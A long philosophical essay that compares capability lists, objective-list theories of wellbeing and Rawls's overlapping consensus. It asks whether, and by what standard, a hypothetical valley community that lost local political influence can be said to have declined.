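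Their disagreement is therefore mostly about purpose, and judging decline does not clearly fit either side's. It is a comparison, which suits Sen, but it also involves claiming that the later state is worse. A critic who chooses the items afterwards can pick whichever goods happen to have fallen. If public reasoning at each date settles the list instead, the later residents might leave political influence off it after a discussion in which few of them still knew how to argue. Sen could reply that such a discussion is not the public reasoning he had in mind. But he would then be treating the ability to take part in public reasoning as something every society must preserve, which is already the beginning of a list.

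Robeyns proposed a middle course in a 2003 article on gender inequality, specifying a procedure for choosing the list but leaving its contents open. She argues that researchers should state their list explicitly and defend it, justify the method that produced it, and describe the items at a level of abstraction that suits their purpose. If they want to apply the list, they should first draw up an ideal version and then cut it down to what is practical to measure or achieve. The list should include every important element, and no item should be reducible to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* places her proposal among lists for empirical research in the social sciences, a narrower task than Nussbaum's.

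The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* question how much the procedure changes, since both philosophers propose a list to highly educated readers, get feedback, amend it and start again. The notes also doubt that Robeyns would let a vote settle the contents. This seems a fair description of what the two do. The procedure would still improve many arguments about decline, because a critic of the later valley would have to publish her list and her reasons before counting the losses. But two critics could follow it carefully and arrive at different lists, and they could not use the procedure to determine who was right.

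### The Humourless Warrior

The philosophers Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell, whom Begon answers, make the most detailed case that Nussbaum's selection is arbitrary. They imagine a Humourless Warrior, who never laughs and settles conflicts by fighting. Seriousness and aggression are both common human traits, yet play is on the list and fighting is not. The community may try to teach the Warrior to laugh when he is a child, and he must pay taxes to support other people's play. Claassen and Düwell argue that reflecting on what makes a life human, or worthy of human dignity, yields only anthropological observations. They say a list of entitlements also requires showing which human features deserve moral protection, and then which of those are important enough for political protection. In their view, Nussbaum conflates these three questions.

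They also reject her earlier method of argument, which tried to show that anyone who denied the importance of, say, living with others would have to give up beliefs by which he defines himself. The Warrior can accept that cost. Claassen and Düwell want an argument that he could reject only by contradicting himself, and they find one in the work of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. In outline, it runs as follows:

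1. A person who acts for a purpose must regard the purpose as good, at least for herself.
2. She must then also value whatever she needs in order to achieve it.
3. Some things are necessary for acting on any purpose at all, such as being alive. Gewirth groups them under freedom and well-being.
4. She must therefore want other people not to interfere with her freedom and well-being.
5. She must claim a right to them, because if she denied the right she would be accepting the interference.
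6. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent, so she must grant the same right to every other agent.

The argument would keep only the capabilities on Nussbaum's list that practical reason requires. It would drop humour, sex and relations with other species, and affiliation would lose its special role. The rest could be ranked by how necessary they are for action, so that life would take priority over play when the two conflict.

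The objection is partly out of date, because in 2011 Nussbaum denied that she derives values from human nature and said that her approach is evaluative from the start. She says that the capacity for cruelty is as natural as any other, and that nobody thinks a child who never develops it has been maimed. She can also defend leaving out the Warrior's aggression on the grounds that exercising it tends to destroy other people's capabilities.

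But Claassen and Düwell are right that she has no single test for admitting an item. Her arguments vary in strength, and her defence of play is the weakest. She points to women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework, and whose exhaustion keeps them from politics, friendship and good health. That shows why leisure matters to other items on the list. When she adds that play is also part of what makes a life worthwhile, she is stating the conclusion that the Warrior disputes.

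Gewirth's argument has its own weak point in the fifth step. A burglar wants the police to leave him alone, but he need not believe that arresting him would wrong him. If wanting non-interference does not commit a person to claiming a right, the argument fails there. The shorter list would also work poorly in the valley. Its later residents can form purposes and act on them over a lifetime, so they have most of what agency requires. It would take a further argument to show that agency also requires a say over schools and roads. Claassen and Düwell may have a firmer foundation, but their list could easily omit the item that the two generations disagree about.

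### Control instead of functioning

Begon keeps the long list but redefines capability. She thinks the Warrior is an easy case, because he can dislike laughter and still accept that it matters in other people's lives. Her harder cases are people who cannot perform a functioning and don't regard this as a loss. A celibate monk has the opportunity for sexual satisfaction and declines it, but many asexual people lack the opportunity because they feel no sexual desire. Some autistic people find it very hard to imagine another person's situation, which is part of affiliation, and many of them say they do not want a cure. If justice requires the opportunity for these functionings, a society must either offer such people something they cannot use or offer treatment on the ground that their lives would otherwise lack dignity. Begon finds the second offer insulting, even when everyone is free to refuse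 it.

Begon's solution is to define a capability as control over a domain of life. The third item on Nussbaum's list would then protect control over sexual expression, which an asexual person could value as much as anyone. Deaf people would be entitled to the resources for the sensory experience they want, including interpreters, suitable schooling and visible traffic signals as well as the offer of a cochlear implant. Begon accepts that adults who control their own health may use that control to have a healthy limb removed.

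Part of Begon's case against Nussbaum rests on passages published in 2000, in which Nussbaum allowed governments sometimes to promote health itself and not just the opportunity for it. In 2011 Nussbaum rejected paternalistic health policies and made one exception for adults, that governments should treat everyone with respect and not offer them the option of humiliation. Begon's examples don't depend on the 2000 passages, because they concern what the opportunities are for.

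The change would affect judgments of decline. Suppose the people of a later generation are much worse at imagining one another's situation. On Nussbaum's definition they have lost part of a central capability, whether they mind or not. On Begon's, whether they have lost any depends on whether they still control their social lives. They have lost some of that control if they want close attachments and can't form them, but it is hard to say what they have lost if they no longer want them and can arrange their lives as they please. Begon could answer that control requires a range of options, so a generation with fewer ways of relating to others has less of it. An observer would then have to decide which missing options matter, and Begon admits that people can pick out the important domains only by looking at the valuable functionings within them. Her definition is fairer to minorities whose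 lives go well without a standard functioning, but it makes it harder to identify a loss that nearly everyone shares.

### How definite and how independent the list is

Like Rawls's supporters, Nussbaum's can say in advance that some changes would count as decline, such as losing all effective influence over institutions, and that others would not, such as freely giving up games or gardening. Many cases in between remain open. Nussbaum requires an adequate education, including literacy and basic mathematics and science, but "adequate" does not tell us whether a school that stops teaching children to argue in public has failed them. She says her approach does not settle the scope of a right to abortion and only shows what to consider in debating it. The list specifies which areas of life to examine much more clearly than how much change within an area counts as a loss.

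Like Rawls's list, Nussbaum's is independent of the tastes of the valley, since the exclusion of the servants and the powerless comments procedure both count as wrongs under it. It is harder to say whether the list is independent of Nussbaum's own time. Her ban on discrimination covers sexual orientation, which few governments would have protected a century ago, and her judgments about dignity reflect her having lived through the movements for women's and disabled people's rights. She would reply that people learned something from those movements, just as they learned that wives may refuse their husbands, and that she can give reasons for the change that do not depend on who won. This is a good defence of adding items to the list. But the same openness allows a later generation to argue for removing one, and people who have never sat on a committee may find it easy to argue against the tenth.

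## Objective-list theories of wellbeing

A person who says that the valley has declined may mean that people there now live worse lives, without blaming its government. Rawls and Nussbaum both decline to judge whether people's lives are worse. Theories of *wellbeing* address this question directly, because philosophers use the word for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is merely useful, like money or medicine.

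### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

The standard classification of theories of wellbeing comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) distinguishes three kinds. On *hedonistic theories*, the best life for a person is the one that makes them happiest. On *desire-fulfilment theories*, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On *objective-list theories*, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. The bad things might include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity.

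A hedonist would conclude that the valley's later residents are doing well if they are as happy as they say. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. For the rest of your life, the machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would not know they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things as well as experience doing them. Hedonists can reply that people enjoy an activity more when they believe it matters for its own sake, so the belief may be useful even if it is false.

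Desire theorists can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since a person who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating one. But they have trouble with desires that someone else has created. In Parfit's example, someone injects you with a drug that makes you strongly desire another dose each morning. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run short. If a life goes better the more desires it fulfils, the injections benefit you, which is hard to believe. Parfit thinks it is more plausible to count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. On that view the injections do not benefit you, because you would prefer not to be an addict.

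People can form even these preferences with little idea of the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, trained as a monk since early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. The valley's later residents, who have never sat on a committee, are in a similar position. A desire theorist can ask instead what people would want if they knew all the facts. Parfit replies with Rawls's example of a man who knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics but still prefers to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting is the best life for him, given that preference. Those who don't must say that some activities are better for him whatever he prefers.

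Objective-list theorists think a person does not want to be deceived because deception is bad for her, whereas desire theorists think her not wanting it is what makes it bad. An item on an objective list can therefore remain good when a whole generation stops wanting it. A critic of the later valley needs a standard of this kind, which does not depend on what people there want.

### Three lists and how they differ from the political ones

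Philosophers have proposed many lists, including these:

- John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the natural-law tradition: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion, as set out in *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020).
- Thomas Hurka, a moral philosopher: pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Best Things in Life*.
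- Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher calls this half a theory, because it omits what is bad for people, and he takes no position on how much each entry matters.

If friendship is on such a list, then having friends makes a person's life better for her, but this does not by itself establish what anyone owes her. Fletcher points out that if something would be good for you, it does not follow that others may foist it on you, and that a person could consistently hold a very élitist view of wellbeing and oppose all paternalism. A critic can say that the valley's people have fewer friends than their grandparents had without claiming that the regional authority should help them make more.

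Most entries on these lists are also functionings, whereas Nussbaum lists capabilities. If the residents have let their friendships lapse but could easily make new ones, they have lost something by each of the three lists above, but not by Nussbaum's.

### Listing goods and explaining them

Fletcher separates *enumerative* theories, which specify the things that are good for people, from *explanatory* theories, which specify why they are good. In ethics, the Ten Commandments enumerate wrong actions, while divine-command theory explains what makes an action wrong. A desire theory is explanatory because it explains why things are good for people and leaves the list to each person's desires. Hedonism is a list with one entry, pleasure. It can conflict with people's own attitudes, as a longer list can, although it can look more respectful of them. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure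 for fear of angering his god, and a hedonist must say that pleasure would be good for this man anyway. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* likewise criticises Parfit's classification for conflating two claims, that goods are objective and that there are several of them.

Some theorists who give a list also explain why the items belong on it. Aristotle argued that the characteristic activity of human beings is to exercise reason, and that their good lies in exercising it well. In earlier work, Hurka developed a modern version called *perfectionism*, which holds that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Other philosophers appeal to basic needs.

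An explanation helps with cases that a list does not mention. If the later residents can no longer chair a meeting, a perfectionist can ask which part of human nature that skill exercised and whether something else now exercises it. A theorist with only a list must decide whether chairing meetings was an achievement, a kind of knowledge or neither.

### Why these goods and no others?

If a theorist states that friendship is good for people and fame is not, without explaining why, the choice looks arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every theory of wellbeing ends in a claim that its supporters cannot explain further. Hedonists can say little about why pleasure, and only pleasure, is good for people, and desire theorists have the same difficulty with the fulfilment of desires.

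This is a fair answer to hedonists and desire theorists who raise the objection, but it does not help anyone choose between two objective lists. Hurka's list includes knowledge and Fletcher's does not, and the fact that hedonists also rely on an unexplained claim supports neither list.

Philosophers compare imagined lives to choose between lists. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* compares two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good. If that life is better for the person living it, we then check whether the candidate itself makes it better, or only some other good that came with it. Hooker argues that achievement passes this test because people often give up pleasure and friends to pursue a great aim, and some never learn that they succeeded. His list is pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy.

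Hooker leaves moral goodness off his list because of what he calls the sympathy test. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or no pleasure, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives, so he infers that we do not really think moral goodness is part of wellbeing. His conclusion is tentative because blame might be blocking our sympathy, although we can blame someone we love and still feel sorry for them. Hurka and Fletcher both include virtue. Fletcher also recommends comparing imagined lives, so much the same method can lead philosophers to different lists.

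The comparison also depends on who makes it. If two people in the later valley were equal in health, friends, achievements and everything else, but only one could influence decisions about the schools, an earlier resident would probably judge that person's life to be better, while a later resident might see no difference.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, looks for a criterion that relies less on intuition. On his account a good belongs on the list if it is *desirable*, and he sets five conditions for that:

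1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it are glad of it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they hardly noticed it before.

Reichlin argues that friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health meet all five conditions. Health does best on the fifth, since people pay little attention to it until they fall ill. Revenge fails the third because the satisfaction it brings is brief.

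An observer could check several of these conditions by asking people, which makes the criterion more definite than intuition. But in the valley, what people want and miss changes. Suppose the authority takes over the schools and the residents resent it for ten years. During that time, a say over the schools meets the fifth condition. A generation later, hardly anyone who had that say is still alive to miss it. Reichlin treats desires as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good, so he could give more weight to people who have lived under both arrangements. Those people know the most about the change, but they may also be the most attached to what they grew up with.

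### Goods that leave a person cold

The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him. Fletcher agrees that some lists deserve this criticism. If a list included only belonging to a certain kind of community, filling certain social roles and doing certain work, a person who loathed all of them could still count as living very well. The early valley's ideal of the good neighbour would make a list of this kind.

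Fletcher's solution is to list only goods that partly consist of attitudes. On his view, friendship is good for a person even if she has never wished for friends, but she cannot have it without affection, just as she cannot achieve something without aiming at it. Reichlin replies that a person may simply find himself in a friendship, and that wanting his friend to be happy does not show that the friendship fulfils his own deepest desires. He relies instead on the prediction that most reasonable people come to value the listed goods once they have experienced them. He accepts that some never will, and that autonomy may be worth less to people who suffer from uncertainty when making decisions.

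Parfit describes a theory that combines the rival views. Perhaps it is good for people to have knowledge, mutual love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and neither having them nor wanting them has much value, if any, without the other. Hooker disagrees. He imagines a woman who for years resents a relationship she did not choose, then realises that it is one of the most significant things in her life. He thinks she has discovered that she was better off all along, and would have been even if she had never realised it. The example persuades partly because she changes her mind. It is harder to believe that a relationship she resented until her death had been good for her, though Hooker would accept that it could be.

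A claim of decline can be true even if the alienation objection is sound. Suppose the combined theory is correct, so that serving on the water committee was good only for people who cared about it. Forcing later residents to serve would do them little good if they did not care about it. But their grandparents served and did care, so the grandparents' lives contained a good that the later lives lack, unless the later residents care as much about something equally worthwhile. A critic can therefore hold that lives in the valley have got worse without believing that anything could benefit people against their will. The objection mainly counts against forcing people to return to the old way of life.

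### What the lists have in common

The table sets the five wellbeing lists beside the two political ones. A dash means that the good has no entry of its own.

| Good | Rawls | Nussbaum | Finnis | Hurka | Fletcher | Hooker | Reichlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship and other relationships | freedom of association | affiliation, emotions | sociability | friendship | friendship | friendship | friendship and other close ties |
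| Knowledge | – | education and use of the mind | knowledge | knowledge | – | important knowledge | knowledge |
| Achievement | – | – | – | achievement | achievement | significant achievement | achievement |
| Directing one's own life | basic liberties, choice of occupation | practical reason | practical reasonableness | – | – | autonomy | autonomy or freedom |
| Pleasure or happiness | – | – | – | pleasure | both | pleasure | – |
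| Life and health | – | life, bodily health, bodily integrity | life | – | – | – | health |
| Beauty and art | – | use of the imagination | aesthetic experience | – | – | at most a kind of knowledge | aesthetic experience |
| Virtue | – | – | – | virtue | virtue | – | – |
| Play | – | play | play | – | – | – | – |
| Self-respect | its social bases | its social bases | – | – | self-respect | – | – |
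| Religion | liberty of conscience | freedom of worship | religion | – | – | – | – |
| Other species | – | living with concern for them | – | – | – | – | – |
| Political influence | political liberties, offices | effective participation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Income or property | income and wealth | property, access to work | – | – | – | – | – |

Friendship is the only good on all five wellbeing lists, and Nussbaum's list includes it too. Reichlin writes that friendship, knowledge and achievement feature in all lists, but Fletcher's has no entry for knowledge and Finnis's has none for achievement. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge is good for someone, achievement or virtue may already explain why, so part of the disagreement is about how to classify the goods.

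Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because they draw on one another and on common sources. Hooker takes his account of significant achievement from Hurka, and Reichlin cites Finnis, Hurka, Fletcher, Hooker and Nussbaum. Aristotle influenced Hurka's perfectionism and Nussbaum's early work, and Finnis starts from Aquinas, who had studied Aristotle closely.

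Reichlin mentions better evidence, which is that philosophers who reject objective lists often insist that their own theories can account for the same goods. They would have little reason to do so if only their opponents valued friendship and knowledge, so friendship is unlikely to be on the list because of one author's taste. But most of the philosophers on both sides work in the same academic tradition, and surveys would be needed to find out how people elsewhere would answer.

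None of the five wellbeing lists has an entry for political influence, although they cover more of life than Rawls's list does. For Hooker, autonomy means having a variety of important options and choosing among them by values one has considered at least once, and the later residents can do that with their careers and marriages. Reichlin comes closest, because he includes political freedoms under autonomy and thinks people notice their value when a democracy fails. A critic could also count the old committee work as achievement. Hooker and Hurka both hold that extended, difficult achievements are worth more than narrow, easy ones, and running a school board for years qualifies. But a resident who spends the same years restoring a derelict orchard may have lost nothing by that measure.

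### Could people with rival doctrines accept such a list?

A value pluralist like Berlin can accept any of these lists fairly easily, because each contains several goods and its author need not rank them on one scale. Citizens with rival comprehensive doctrines will find this harder, because an objective list is a claim about what makes a life good, which is much of what religions and philosophies disagree about.

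People often disagree more about why the goods on a list are good than about which goods belong on it. Finnis belongs to a school that starts from Aquinas and holds that practical reason grasps certain goods as self-evidently desirable. *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, published by Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism, includes marriage and "harmony with God" in the school's list, and an atheist cannot accept the latter. Accepting perfectionism means believing that human nature can be perfected and that wellbeing consists in perfecting it. Leaving out the explanation is a weakness in a philosophical theory, but it makes a list easier to agree on because people can supply their own reasons.

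People would disagree about some entries even without an explanation. An ascetic would reject pleasure. A believer who has never examined the faith she has held since childhood lacks autonomy as Hooker defines it, and she may see no loss in that. Almost everyone praises virtue, but people would disagree about what it requires, and the earlier residents might have thought that a virtuous servant stays out of the hall.

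Without its most disputed entries, an objective list still includes friendship, knowledge, health and perhaps achievement. People of many doctrines could accept these as goods whose loss is regrettable, provided that nobody presents the list as complete or uses it to justify coercion. An observer could then say that the valley's people have fewer friends than their grandparents had, and that this counts against the later date. The observer could not conclude from this short list alone that lives there are worse overall, because its supporters still disagree about what else belongs on it and how much weight each entry has.

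Averages would also be misleading. Hooker argues that each good adds less to a life the more of it the life already contains, so a person with many achievements and no friends would benefit greatly from one friendship. By the same reasoning, losing a friend is far worse for someone who had one than for someone who had ten, so a small fall in the average number of friends could hide the harm to a few people who have none left.

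## How an overlapping consensus is meant to form

People of many doctrines can agree that losing one's friends or health is bad. Political influence, which the valley lost, is a harder case, because people's views about who should govern often come from their religion or philosophy. Rawls tried to explain how people who disagree about religion and philosophy could still agree on political matters. His explanation concerned principles of justice for a constitutional democracy, but it could also apply to a list of goods that citizens use to judge whether their society has declined.

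### The same principles for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) traces the problem to the Wars of Religion that followed the Reformation. Since no single doctrine can unite a free society, its citizens need a conception of justice that does not depend on one. Rawls limits this conception to the main political, social and economic institutions and builds it from ideas already familiar in a democracy, such as that citizens are free and equal and that society is a fair system of cooperation. He tries not to assert or deny any religious or philosophical account of why citizens are equal. A Christian can believe that God made them equal, and a follower of Kant can trace their equality to reason. Rawls describes this restraint as applying the principle of toleration to philosophy.

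Citizens then look for support for the principles within their own doctrines. Rawls compares them to theorems that people derive from different premises. In his example, a religious believer accepts the principles because her account of faith requires toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill accepts them as part of a wider liberal philosophy. A third citizen has no complete doctrine, but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

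The residents of the valley could agree about the water committee in the same way. A devout resident might hold that God made everyone a steward of the river. An admirer of Mill might think that people develop their faculties by taking part in public decisions. The orchard keeper may have no theory but think it fair that people who depend on the river have a say over it. All of them would count abolishing the committee as a loss, without needing to accept one another's reasons.

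Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is to its advantage. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, either side would have ended the truce on becoming dominant. Rawls's test of an overlapping consensus is whether each group would still support the principles if it gained power. A baseline that rested on a truce would be a poor tool for comparing dates decades apart, since the next majority could replace it.

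### From truce to consensus

Rawls thinks that a truce can develop into a consensus over several generations. At first people accept liberal principles reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil strife. In *Political Liberalism* he adds a middle stage, the *constitutional consensus*. At this stage people accept principles such as voting rights and freedom of political speech for their own sake. But the agreement is narrow, because it covers little beyond the procedures of democratic government, and shallow, because people have not agreed on any idea of society or of the citizen that would explain the principles.

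The first change is possible because most people's doctrines are loose. Few believers have worked out whether their religion implies, merely permits or conflicts with a liberal constitution. They can come to value the constitution for what it does, such as putting religious liberty beyond the reach of a majority vote. If they later notice a conflict with their doctrine, Rawls expects many to revise the doctrine and keep the constitution.

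Disputes then extend the agreement. A party that wants support from outside its own church must find arguments that outsiders can accept. Rules about voting and free speech also leave open questions such as how much schooling or income citizens need, and people who argue about these questions have to say what they think citizens are owed and why. An overlapping consensus has formed when people agree on those underlying ideas as well as on the procedures.

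Rawls does not think an overlapping consensus is bound to form, or that it would be permanent if it did. He describes tolerance, fairness and readiness to meet others halfway as a society's political capital, which builds up slowly and depreciates unless people keep renewing it. A society could therefore decline by his standards while its constitution stayed the same.

The mechanism also poses a problem for using consensus as evidence. If people adjust their doctrines to institutions that serve them well, the valley's later residents could adjust theirs to the regional authority. The devout might come to see obedience to competent officials as a duty, and the orchard keeper might be glad of the free evenings. Their agreement could be sincere and survive a change of majority. Rawls would answer that they have not agreed on a conception that treats citizens as free and equal. This is a good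 answer, but it relies on the content of the conception, not on the fact that people share it.

### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls asks for agreement only among people who hold *reasonable* doctrines. According to Stark's summary in *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009), a reasonable person is committed to fair cooperation among free and equal people. She also recognises the *burdens of judgment*, the reasons why people who think honestly and carefully still reach different conclusions. She accepts a duty of civility, which obliges citizens to justify their positions on fundamental questions in terms that others could accept. Reasonable people think it wrong to use political power to suppress other reasonable doctrines. This definition excludes crusaders, racists and anyone who would make one church compulsory, however intelligent or sincere they are.

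Critics can object that agreement on equal citizenship is true by definition if only people who already accept it count. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, points out that the consensus becomes partly hypothetical, since it depends on what suitably specified people would accept and not on what everyone does accept.

The objection is right that toleration and equal citizenship come with the definition, but it doesn't follow that reasonable people would agree on anything more detailed, such as the list of primary goods. Rawls doubts whether utilitarians can join the consensus, because suppressing some people's liberties might turn out to be the best way to maximise total welfare. He hopes that they can revise or interpret their view to support the principles, perhaps as an indirect means to welfare, but he would have no need to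 hope if the definition guaranteed agreement. Nussbaum notes that Rawls also made no attempt to prove that a consensus would eventually form.

Nussbaum wants "reasonable" to exclude fewer people. According to *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, she distinguishes a purely ethical sense of the word from one that adds demands on how well people reason, and thinks the added demands create a problem for political liberals about respect for persons. In *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism. (Part II)*, she proposes that reasonable doctrines are simply those that reasonable citizens hold. A resident who plans her life by astrology but respects her neighbours' equal rights would count as reasonable. This seems right for a baseline, because her muddled beliefs about astrology are no reason to ignore her view of what the valley has lost.

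Rawls admits his restraint has limits. If someone insists that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil war, other citizens may have to deny it, and so assert part of a doctrine they had hoped to leave out. An observer who says the valley was right to admit the servants to the hall must likewise say that some earlier residents were wrong.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best-known attempt to get people of rival doctrines to accept one list began in 1947, when UNESCO sent scholars and public figures a questionnaire about the philosophical basis of human rights. Most of the replies came from Europe and North America, although Gandhi and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu also replied. In his introduction to the published collection, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed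 ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they did agree, on condition that nobody asked them why. Maritain concluded that people could share practical principles while justifying them with irreconcilable theories.

The diplomats who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also left out justifications. Brazil proposed saying that human beings are made in the image of God, but the final text mentions neither God nor nature as the source of rights. Article 1, which Katzer quotes, states that all human beings "are born free and equal in dignity and rights".

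On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Six of the abstaining states were communist, including the Soviet Union. The other two were South Africa, which had just begun to build apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, whose delegate objected to the right to change one's religion. The larger gap in the consensus was the people who had no vote. Only four African states, including South Africa, belonged to the United Nations. Most Africans and many Asians lived under colonial rule and were represented, if at all, by the governments that ruled them. Germany and Japan, recently defeated, had no seats.

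Rawls's test is whether an agreement lasts when power shifts, and power did shift after the Declaration was adopted. By 1966 the United Nations had about twice as many members as it had then, many of them former colonies, and the General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights without a vote against. The covenant turns much of the Declaration into treaty law, and Katzer counts more than 160 ratifications by 2010. This is some evidence that the list of rights reflected more than the preferences of the countries that wrote it.

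It is much weaker evidence of an overlapping consensus, because governments voted rather than Buddhists, Catholics or Marxists, and a government may sign a treaty to please its allies. Katzer thinks a considerable portion of the signatories endorse the rights only in words. Under Maritain's condition, people who never discuss why they accept a right will also struggle to settle what it requires. Rawls calls agreement on principles worthless unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and apply the principles. The valley's authority could sincerely affirm that everyone has a right to take part in government and cite its comments procedure as proof that it respects that right. Surveys, rather than treaties, can show how far ordinary people in different countries endorse such goods.

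### Nussbaum's case for agreement on her list

Nussbaum thinks people can reach an overlapping consensus on her ten capabilities, both within and across nations. The list includes no theory of the soul or the purpose of life, so believers can connect its idea of human dignity with their own convictions. Rawls hoped for consensus only within societies that already have democratic traditions, whereas Nussbaum wants each nation to write its own constitution to embody the capabilities.

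Nussbaum contrasts this position with *perfectionist liberalism*, which bases the state on an ideal of the good life. (Hurka's perfectionism, a theory of wellbeing, is a separate view.) Her main examples are John Stuart Mill and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a good life in modern societies must be autonomous. She accuses such liberals of trying to replace existing religions with a religion of utility or autonomy. This overstates their policies, since both would let believers worship as they please. Her better point is that a state founded on their ideals would tell many citizens that their own ideals are inferior.

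Some critics think Nussbaum's own position is close to the one she rejects. Barclay (2003), in *What kind of liberal is Martha Nussbaum?*, objected that the list expresses a full liberal ideal, and Nussbaum replied in the same issue. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* reports a similar complaint, that a theory of what makes a life truly human is closer in scope to Roman Catholicism than to an account of just institutions. The items on emotions, play and other species extend well beyond what people need as citizens. Nussbaum can reply that breadth alone does not make the list a doctrine, because she asks people to accept only that everyone should have these opportunities, and leaves each person to decide what they are worth.

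The charge is harder for Nussbaum to answer when she discounts what people say they want. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that her treatment of *adaptive preferences*, which people form by getting used to limited options, keeps the perfectionism that she otherwise gave up. Critics of the later valley face the same difficulty if they discount its residents' contentment, since people with different doctrines will disagree about what the residents would want in better conditions.

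### Obedience and unused capabilities

Many religious people think that obeying God, scripture or a superior matters more than choosing for oneself. They may distrust a list that secures choices in nearly every part of life and gives a special role to critical reflection on one's plans.

The usual reply is that nobody has to use a capability. A nun who has vowed obedience no longer plans her own days, but she may leave the convent, and by Nussbaum's standard she loses no capability if she stays. She may also think that obedience to God is worth little when the law compels it. If so, she can support the capability to choose for a reason from her own faith, as Rawls's account requires.

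The reply is weaker for believers whose ideal is a community rather than a personal vocation. In some families people obey their elders without thinking of it as a choice. Once everyone knows that refusal is possible, obedience becomes one option among several, and people who valued it as something beyond choice lose what they cared about. The problem is sharpest for parents, because a child must learn to reflect on her life before she can decline to. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Rawls asks relatively little of such parents in *Political Liberalism*. Their children should know, for example, that liberty of conscience exists and that leaving the faith is not a crime. Nussbaum asks for more, since she counts a cultivated ability to think critically among the things a society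 owes everyone.

Other believers want people besides themselves to obey their doctrine. A father who thinks he should choose his daughter's husband will not be satisfied to hear that people need not use their capabilities, because his daughter may still use hers. Rewording the list to win him over would mean abandoning her. Political liberals would call his doctrine unreasonable, at least on this point, and so set his objection aside without winning his agreement.

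These differences affect which claims of decline a devout resident could accept. Suppose her grandparents' generation followed the elders in everything and the young now decide for themselves. She may call this a decline, but it would not count as one on Nussbaum's list. If the elders gained the power to stop people from leaving, she could agree that those who want to go had lost something, even if she thought leaving would be a mistake.

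### Reproduction and play

Brooks notes in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* that Nussbaum's list includes reproductive choice under bodily integrity, which Roman Catholics and others would not accept from the outset. The list also includes play, which he doubts the Puritans could have accepted as a good. He argues that citizens should reach such conclusions by giving one another reasons, and that building them into the list prevents that discussion. He does not claim that Nussbaum is wrong about either item.

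A Puritan can choose not to use the capability for play, and his remaining grievance is that he must help pay for other people's recreation. A Catholic who opposes abortion believes that those who have one harm someone else, so being free not to have one herself does not answer her objection. Nussbaum's later statement that her approach does not settle the scope of abortion rights reduces the conflict, but it also makes the item less definite.

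Brooks proposes a middle way between Sen and Nussbaum. Sen wanted Rawls to turn his primary goods into capabilities. Rawls thought capabilities were too hard to measure publicly and too close to a comprehensive doctrine. Brooks would use Nussbaum's list as a fuller account of primary goods, instead of making it the object of an overlapping consensus. He argues that a definite list with thresholds avoids the measurement problem and falls short of a comprehensive doctrine. The list would then describe the social minimum that citizens are owed, and every doctrine would no longer have to accept it at the start.

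It is unclear whether moving the list to another part of the theory helps. Rawls treats primary goods as a publicly recognised basis for comparing people's positions, so the Catholic would meet the disputed item again when her fellow citizens used the list to compare her position with theirs. Brooks also suggests making the items less specific, which would do more to bring her into the consensus. The list might then say that people should be safe from assault and leave abortion to legislation. Most residents of the valley could use such a list to judge whether life there had become more dangerous.

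### Possible agreement and justification to each person

Even if people could agree on the list, the state might not be justified in imposing it on them. Stark starts from the liberal demand, described by Larmore, that principles be justifiable to everyone they bind, and grounds it in people's ability to act for reasons. Rawls meets this demand by asking what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Nussbaum drops the social contract, partly because it leaves out people with severe cognitive impairments, and tries to meet the demand by showing that an overlapping consensus on her list is possible.

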